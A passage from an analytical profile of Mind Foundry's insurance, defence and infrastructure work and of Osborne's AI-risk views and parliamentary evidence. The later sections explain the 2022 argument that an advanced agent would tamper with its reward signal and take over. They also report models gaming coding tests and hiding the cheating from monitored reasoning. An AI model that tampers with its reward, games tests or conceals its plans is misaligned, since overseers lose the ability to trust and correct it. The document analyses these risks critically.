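Two later agreements list much larger sums, which are spending limits rather than orders. Stotles' *Mind Foundry Enterprise Agreement (UK5) Transparency Notice*, a copy of a government notice on a commercial tender site, describes an agreement worth up to £19.9m that lets any part of the ministry buy AI, software and related services from Mind Foundry. In January 2026, Contracts Finder (2026) listed Mind Foundry among 26 suppliers on a framework for Asgard, a British Army programme for digital tools that support decisions. The £180m limit covers all 26 companies, and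 the notice gives each company's contract a nominal value of £1. Neither notice mentions Nightingale or Sentry.

### Insurance

Fraud detection has the most detailed results. Aioi's European subsidiary used to flag suspicious claims with fixed rules, but the rules became less effective over time and investigators could not tell which flags to examine first. Mind Foundry built a replacement that uses more than seven years of data and 20 million documents, according to the company's *Reducing the Cost of Fraudulent Claims with Aioi Nissay Dowa Europe*. The system gives each claim a fraud score, and investigators start with the claims most likely to be fraudulent.

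Mind Foundry and Mind Foundry's *Gain an edge, and improve upon it day after day* add further figures:

| Reported result | What it means | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| 800% more automated referrals kept by the fraud department | Nine times as many flagged claims seemed worth pursuing | Jan Martin, the insurer's head of third-party claims |
| 120% more fraud detected | 2.2 times as much as before | Martin, and Greg Cole, its UK claims director |
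| Over 50% fewer false positives | Less than half as many false alarms | Martin |
| 2% saved on capped indemnity spending in 2022, then 4% | Lower payments on claims, probably counting each claim only up to a limit | Mind Foundry for 2022, Martin for the later figure |
| 52% more value from continuous learning in 2023 | A gain over a simulated model that did not learn | Mind Foundry |

These figures are more credible than the claims for Nightingale because named managers at the customer support them. But the managers do so in Mind Foundry's publicity, and the customer's parent company is an investor in Mind Foundry.

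The figures are also hard to interpret without the underlying numbers. If all the detected fraud came from automated referrals, the share of retained referrals leading to a detected fraud would have fallen by about three-quarters, since there were nine times as many referrals but only 2.2 times as much detected fraud. If automated referrals had previously led to only 15% of detected fraud, that share could have stayed the same. The published results do not show which is closer to the truth. Cole also said detection had risen by 120% within the first month, when many suspected frauds would probably still have been unresolved.

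The 52% figure comes from comparing a model that keeps learning with a frozen copy. A fair test of continuous metalearning needs that comparison, among other things, but Mind Foundry does not define "value". The case study Mind Foundry wrote about the same system for the British government's assurance portfolio gives no performance figures.

In Japan, Aioi and Mind Foundry built a related model after a scandal over inflated car-repair bills. They trained it on 4.2 million pieces of data about repair estimates to predict which repair shops were likely to commit fraud. Human inspectors then visit the shops and make the final decision. The project won two industry awards, but Mind Foundry does not report how often the inspectors agreed with the model.

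Another project used driving data to find customers who made deliveries in cars insured only for private use. Mind Foundry's *Unlocking telematics data with Aioi Nissay Dowa Europe* reports more than 100 such customers, 40,000 trips outside policy terms in the first 30 days, and 99.4% accuracy. That accuracy could be misleading, because if only 0.6% of customers made deliveries, a model that never flagged anyone would also be 99.4% accurate. Cole told Mind Foundry that the insurer could encourage these customers to arrange suitable cover, so they could still claim after an accident.

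There is less evidence on pricing. In *Navigating the AI Trust Fall in Insurance*, Mind Foundry promises tools to build pricing models, explain them and monitor their performance. Aioi's European subsidiary was a customer for this work, but the entry on the case-study website includes no results. Mind Foundry also built the insurer a model to predict losses above £50,000.

The University of Oxford's *New R&D Lab opens in Oxford to apply AI* says that the partners behind the Aioi lab had achieved improvements in driving safety before it opened. TechRound lists projects on driving behaviour and crash detection. Neither source gives crash rates for drivers with and without the technology, which would be the most direct evidence of safer driving.

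### When the system flags an honest claim

Mind Foundry's system uses phone numbers to look for connections. If a customer claims for a damaged car and gives a number that once belonged to someone in a fraud ring, the system might give the claim a high score and move it up the investigators' list.

The investigator sees the score, the reasons for it, similar claims and earlier notes. If the reasons include the phone number, the investigator can ask when the customer started using it and clear the claim quickly. With only a score, they would have to search the whole file without knowing what to look for. Phil Norris, the insurer's chief product innovation officer, called the explanation of the score a key feature of the system.

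There appears to be no published account of what the insurer tells customers whose claims receive high scores. A customer who hears only that a claim is under review cannot know that an old phone number is the problem, and so cannot know to offer the phone contract that would resolve it.

British data-protection law lets customers ask for the personal data an insurer holds about them and have mistakes corrected, but insurers can withhold information if releasing it would make fraud harder to detect. The law adds safeguards for important decisions made entirely by computer, but these may not apply here because an investigator decides. Customers can also complain to the insurer and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between people and financial companies.

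To correct the mistake fully, the insurer would need to do more than clear the claim. It would need to remove the false connection to the fraud ring, or the customer's next claim could also get a high score. It would also need to record the claim as honest so that the model was not trained on a false example of fraud. Mind Foundry says results also go back into national fraud databases used by other insurers, so an error could affect how another insurer treats the customer. Mind Foundry does not explain whether only confirmed frauds enter those databases, or how an insurer withdraws a mistaken entry.

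### Bridges and public bodies

Windward is a set of tools for inspecting and maintaining infrastructure. The engineering company WSP tested Windward's inspection app on rail bridges and footbridges in South Wales in December 2024. Inspectors used the app instead of clipboards and sketches, and its AI identified and measured defects in their photographs. Mind Foundry's *Enhancing bridge inspection efficiency with WSP* reports that planning and inspection each took 30% less time, and reporting took 50% less.

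The company says these figures come from completing a project with and without the app, which is a better basis than most of its case studies describe. But it doesn't report how many bridges were involved or how many defects the AI missed. It also claims a 48% cost saving over the whole life of a structure, which must be a projection because a one-month pilot cannot measure costs that build up over decades. WSP's John Bennetts agreed that the app reduces costs and improves data, but gave no numbers.

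At the time of the case study the app was still in beta, so customers could try it before its full release. Mind Foundry's *Artificial Intelligence for Infrastructure* also offered tools for remote surveys and for deciding when to carry out repairs. Megaproject's *Machine learning and digital custodianship could help Network Rail with asset inspections* discussed how the technology could help Network Rail, which owns Britain's railway network, but did not report a contract. According to Mind Foundry, engineers from Network Rail and Leeds City Council sat on a steering committee, which made them advisers but not necessarily customers.

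Oxfordshire County Council, one of two other public bodies that worked with the company, used its software to plan where to put electric-car chargers, according to Mind Foundry's *Artificial Intelligence*. Paul Gambrell, who led the council's work on integrating electric vehicles, said the system could make this planning easier and more accurate than anything the council had used before. The system was still in development when he said this, and Mind Foundry does not say how many chargers the council placed with its help.

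The Scottish Government paid for a project on explainable AI, "starting with Police Scotland". Its *CivTech Sprint 1* (2023) records a £50,000 award to Mind Foundry, chosen from eight offers. Mind Foundry had 12 weeks, from December 2020 to March 2021, to build a basic working product. The company says the result let people with different levels of technical skill examine how AI affected decisions and give it feedback. Scottish AI's *Develop Public Sector Capacity for AI Adoption* later described plans to apply the work to a project about children, which suggests that officials found it useful. There is no public report of Police Scotland using the system.

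## Osborne's argument and parliamentary evidence on AI risk

Osborne's main theoretical argument about AI risk concerns agents that choose their own actions, over a long period, to get as much reward as they can. Reward is the signal that developers train a learning agent to maximise, such as the score in a video game. In *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Osborne argued that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably try to seize control of the signal. The systems Mind Foundry describes selling are of a different kind.

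Cohen, the lead author, was a doctoral student working with Osborne at Oxford. He and Hutter, an AI theorist, wrote a plain-language version for The Conversation, *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*. They concluded that deploying such an agent "would likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity". According to Oxford University's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, the danger is that the agent would outcompete people for resources, leaving no energy for growing food.

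### The box and the camera

Cohen explained the argument in a long Hear This Idea interview, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. He starts with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1, which is always correct and shows how good the world is as a fraction of how good it could be. A camera points at the box, software reads the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as its reward.

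Two explanations fit everything the agent has seen so far:

- The reward is the number on the box, so the way to get more is to improve the world.
- The reward is the number the camera sees, so the way to get more is to control the camera's view.

As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, both explanations predict the same rewards. The agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the number on the paper, so the agent rejects the first explanation and stops trying to improve the state of the world.

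Holding up the paper permanently would not be enough, because people would notice and switch the agent off. To secure its reward for a long time, the agent would have to stop anyone from interfering. The reward would never be completely secure, so the agent would still seek more energy and equipment if they could cut the chance of losing it from one in a million to one in ten million.

Whether the test with the paper is worthwhile depends on how many steps remain. Suppose the agent earns 0.7 a step by doing useful work and could earn 1 a step by controlling the camera's view. It gives the camera explanation only a 1% chance of being right, and running the test means giving up one step's reward. With 1,000 steps left, the expected gain is 0.01 × 0.3 × 1,000 = 3, so the agent should run the test, but with five steps left the expected gain is only 0.015, so it should not.

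Cohen's account of the argument has six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from, at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It does not start out treating the camera explanation as far less likely than the box explanation.
4. Testing the two explanations costs little.
5. The agent has enough possible actions that some course of action would let it take control.
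6. An advanced agent can probably beat weaker opponents, including people, at any game it is possible to win.

The first four lead the agent to prefer the camera to the box. The last two turn that preference into a catastrophe.

### Objections and replies

Cohen accepts that a system might do well at narrow tasks out of habit, without any theory of where its reward comes from. But an agent that moves through a series of unfamiliar video games, Cohen replies, has to work out what scores points in its first few attempts at each one. *General agents need world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) gives this reply some mathematical support. It proves that any agent able to generalise to goals with several steps must have learned a predictive model of its environment. That model need not include the cameras and wires that deliver the reward, however, so the proof covers only part of what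 Cohen assumes.

The third assumption fails for a chess program. "I get a reward for winning" is much simpler than the theory that a computer on Earth is simulating the game and might be open to tampering, so the program would never use a move to test that theory. Cohen expects this difference in simplicity to disappear for agents that have to understand computers and cameras anyway to do their work.

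One of Cohen's interviewers suggested ruling out the camera explanation in training by occasionally covering the box and pressing a button to tell the agent that those readings do not count. Cohen replied that the agent could conclude that its reward is whatever the camera sees when nobody is pressing the button. Still, each exception makes that explanation more complicated, and he thought it worth studying whether enough exceptions would lead an agent to dismiss it.

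Developers could also build agents that deliberately violate the argument's assumptions. Cohen has designed a pessimistic agent that judges each plan by the worst outcome that any plausible model predicts. Some model will predict disaster for any drastic new plan, so the agent avoids such plans. Another option is an agent that maximizes only the next hour's reward, which leaves little time for a takeover, although the agent might still tamper with the clock that ends the hour. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues proposed design principles meant to remove the incentive to tamper. The 2022 argument is therefore best read as predicting what ordinary progress will produce if developers take no special care.

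The assumptions about takeover have the least evidence. Large groups of people have tried to conquer the world and failed, as the interviewer pointed out, and several AIs might hold each other in check. Cohen answered that two equally capable agents would do better to cooperate, since they could both have maximum reward forever if they shut people out. This casts doubt on whether rivalry would protect anyone, but it does not show that a takeover is possible. Cohen also thinks developers could prevent one by sealing the agent in a room with its operator, letting it communicate only through text on a screen, and ending its task before the operator leaves.

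The most fundamental objection is that trained systems need not pursue reward at all, as AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). On this view, training is less like giving a dog treats than like breeding from the best-behaved dog in a litter, whose puppies behave well without learning that anyone was assessing them.

Cohen replied that an agent that has to work out new goals as it goes along must treat something it observes, such as a score or a user saying "perfect", as evidence of success. The agent can tamper with that observation, he said, whatever it is called. He also doubted that a system could collect far more reward than any person without trying to.

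The first reply is convincing for agents that keep learning from feedback while they work, but weaker for a model that receives no score after training. Such a model may have learned some other goal that happened to coincide with high scores in training. That goal could also be dangerous, but not for the reason the 2022 argument gives. Cohen answers that agents that never see their reward during use will be less useful for some tasks.

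Evolution looks like a counterexample, because it selected people for having descendants, yet people use contraception. Cohen replied that evolution is slow and acts only on lives that people actually live. A learning algorithm with a model of the world could prepare an agent for sperm banks before any existed. So training might tie an agent to its reward more tightly than evolution tied people to reproduction, though nobody has shown that it will.

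Real AI models have gamed the tests used to grade them. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that a model in training on coding tasks had learned to make tests pass without solving the problems. When they penalised it for mentioning such plans in its written reasoning, it kept cheating but stopped mentioning them. In June 2025, the evaluator METR reported that OpenAI's o3, when asked to make a program faster, had instead looked up and returned the answer the scoring system had already calculated.

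These results support the claim that capable systems will exploit a gap between the score and its purpose. They are much weaker evidence for the rest of the argument, because the models exploited easily accessible flaws on single tasks and did not try to keep control of their scores afterwards. They also don't settle Turner's objection, since a model may cheat because cheating earned high scores in training, without having the score itself as a goal.

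### Evidence to Parliament

Osborne and Cohen gave evidence to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee on 25 January 2023, in the first public session of its inquiry into AI governance. According to the official transcript, the committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), it was Cohen who said that superhuman AI "could kill everyone". He compared training it to training a bear with a bag of treats, since the bear would probably just take the bag. But in later remarks to the MPs, Osborne endorsed everything Cohen had said.

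Osborne also called the bleak scenario realistic because AI researchers are trying to reproduce whatever let humans change the face of the Earth. If they succeeded, Osborne said, AI would pose as much risk to people as people had posed to the dodo. Osborne thought AI might far exceed human abilities this century but did not expect this soon, citing ChatGPT's inability to work out how to join two pieces of paper with a sticking plaster. That limitation did not last long.

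Exeter College, Oxford, noted Professor Maike Osborne's fondness for animal analogies in *Fellow in Engineering Science Professor Maike Osborne speaks*. One was about a dog in Paris in 1908 that received a steak for rescuing a child from the Seine, and was later found to be pushing children in. The story illustrates a simpler problem than the box in the 2022 argument does. The dog's owners rewarded the wrong thing and could have fixed that by rewarding something else, whereas the agent in the 2022 argument has a reason to cheat even though the box measures exactly the right thing.

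Osborne said that a "massive AI arms race" was under way between the United States and China and among technology companies. Computer Weekly led its report of the hearing with this warning. She cited Google, which had called back its founders and said it would accept more risk in releasing AI tools because of competition from OpenAI. When the chair, Greg Clark, asked whether "arms race" was a metaphor, she said it was quite literal, since AI can control drones and analyse satellite images, and the first country to master a technology may gain an enormous strategic advantage. She wanted governments to rule out such races, adopt the precautionary principle and gain as much time as possible.

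**Nuclear weapons.** Osborne found hope in arms control, since countries had been fairly good at regulating the use of nuclear weapons for several decades, even though a country that used them successfully would gain a similar advantage. If governments came to see advanced AI as comparably dangerous, they might agree on similar rules. Cohen made the same point with an imaginary button on Mars that is labelled "geopolitical dominance" but kills everyone. Nobody who understood the button would race to reach it. The weakness in both comparisons is that governments would first have to agree about the danger. That is harder for AI than for nuclear weapons, whose explosions are visible proof, because many experts dispute the 2022 paper's argument for the danger.

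The two witnesses proposed different approaches to regulation. Osborne wanted regulators to judge each application on its merits, under principles that countries would ideally share. He separated normative questions, about which uses to allow, from technical ones, such as how far a system should be able to explain itself. Cohen wanted rules specifically for agents that plan over the long term using a learned model of the world. Regulators could use both approaches, since Cohen's rules would not cover a biased hiring tool, and judging applications alone could miss a dangerous agent built for a harmless purpose.

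Osborne first said that the law should ban police use of facial recognition but, when pressed for reasons, said that this perhaps went too far and that a ban was at least something to consider. Mind Foundry's work for the Scottish police was different, Osborne said, because it involved processing case reports and picking out relevant text to help unify large databases. It is unclear whether this work was part of the explainable-AI project funded by the Scottish Government.

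Insurance came up only in connection with self-driving cars, which she said would need new insurance products before consumers would trust them.

### What the committee did with the evidence

The renamed House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published its interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence*, in August 2023. The MPs set out twelve challenges for governments and drew on Osborne's evidence for several of them, citing it on explainability, the automation of routine work and the case for shared international principles. The last was the "existential challenge", where they reported Osborne's comparison with nuclear weapons and quoted Cohen's remark about a button on Mars. They added that a shared understanding and an inspection system like those for nuclear weapons would be a significant diplomatic and technical challenge.

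The committee wanted protection against the risk but was less alarmed by the technology than the two witnesses were. It warned against seeing AI as magic, or as a way to build conscious machines that improve themselves and make their own choices. It also did not support Osborne's call to play for time. It was unconvinced that anyone could deliver a pause in developing certain kinds of AI, and instead urged the government to speed up regulation, starting with a narrow AI bill in the next session of Parliament.

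The committee published its final report in May 2024. It accepted the existing approach of leaving regulation to each sector's regulators, according to WiredGov's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*. It also asked the next government to report to Parliament every quarter on whether that approach was working and whether the government's own conditions for legislating had been met, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Will UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*. UK Parliament's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* lists the government's published responses to both reports.

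Osborne and Cohen also sent the inquiry two written submissions. Mind Foundry does not appear in the interim report's list of written evidence.

### Later statements on measurement and jobs

Osborne has since put more weight on measurement. In her undated profile on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a charity that works on catastrophic risks, she calls AI "a real existential threat" and says that researchers' ability to measure AI systems is falling behind their ability to build them. She founded the Bayesian Governance Lab at Oxford to work on this problem. In September 2026, Osborne and Barez argued that better tools for measuring the safety of advanced AI were urgently needed.

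Osborne proposes applying the methods behind Mind Foundry to AI itself. A benchmark usually gives a model one score, without showing how uncertain the score is or when it will go out of date. Osborne wants evaluators to keep a running estimate of a system's abilities, with its uncertainty, and to choose each new test by weighing what they would learn against the resources it would take. This is close to Bayesian optimisation, with the AI system in place of the resource-intensive experiment. Safety claims would come with their assumptions and an expiry date, because every update to a system makes earlier tests less informative.

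She is particularly interested in whether, and how soon, anyone could tell that AI systems had begun to speed up AI research beyond what people could oversee. She also accepts that testing may have limits, since a system that recognises a test may behave differently in use, and better statistics cannot recover information that the test never produced.

Osborne is also widely known for a 2013 estimate, made with the economist Carl Benedikt Frey, that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation. She and Frey were estimating what computers might become able to do over a decade or two, not forecasting unemployment. In a 2023 reappraisal, they concluded that generative AI had extended automation to some creative work and online conversation, but that face-to-face work would keep much of its value.

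### Warning of an arms race while selling to defence

Osborne told MPs that AI was a military technology and that countries were racing to master it. Mind Foundry, which now describes itself as a defence company, already had a Ministry of Defence contract for Project Gemini at the time of the hearing. Osborne described the company's police work to the committee but did not mention the contract, and no MP asked about defence customers. Osborne's testimony and Future of Life Institute profile do not address whether the company's defence work is consistent with these warnings.

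The case that they conflict starts from her own definition. Her examples of the literal arms race were drone control and satellite recognition, and neither needs a superhuman agent. Software that helps a navy classify sonar contacts faster belongs in the same category, and a rival navy that sees it work has a reason to buy its own. Her nuclear comparison adds to the case, because several nuclear powers rely on hidden submarines to deter a first strike. AI that made submarines much easier to find could weaken the deterrence that has helped keep nuclear weapons unused. Nightingale is built for anti-submarine work, though nothing published about it suggests an effect on that scale.

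The argument that Osborne's warnings are consistent with Mind Foundry's defence work rests on the difference between narrow tools and general agents. The 2022 argument applies to agents that make long-term plans to secure reward. Mind Foundry says Nightingale and Sentry turn sensor readings into estimates for people to act on. Cohen told the committee that he would not expect a takeover from systems that only make predictions. Osborne said military applications of AI needed appropriate consideration, but she did not ask for a ban. In her profile, she names defence among the sensitive uses that make safer systems necessary now. A defender of the company could add that armed forces will buy AI anyway and are better off with suppliers who report uncertainty, though every competitor in an arms race can make a similar argument.

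The distinction between tools and agents answers the fear of takeover well, but it answers the fear of an arms race much less well, because competition can make people less cautious with narrow tools too. Much therefore depends on how closely human operators actually supervise the software. Osborne warned the committee against using a "human dummy" to rubber-stamp an AI's decisions. If Nightingale saves as much time as Mind Foundry claims, a navy could let its operators use that time to check the software's conclusions, or it could give them more contacts to assess.
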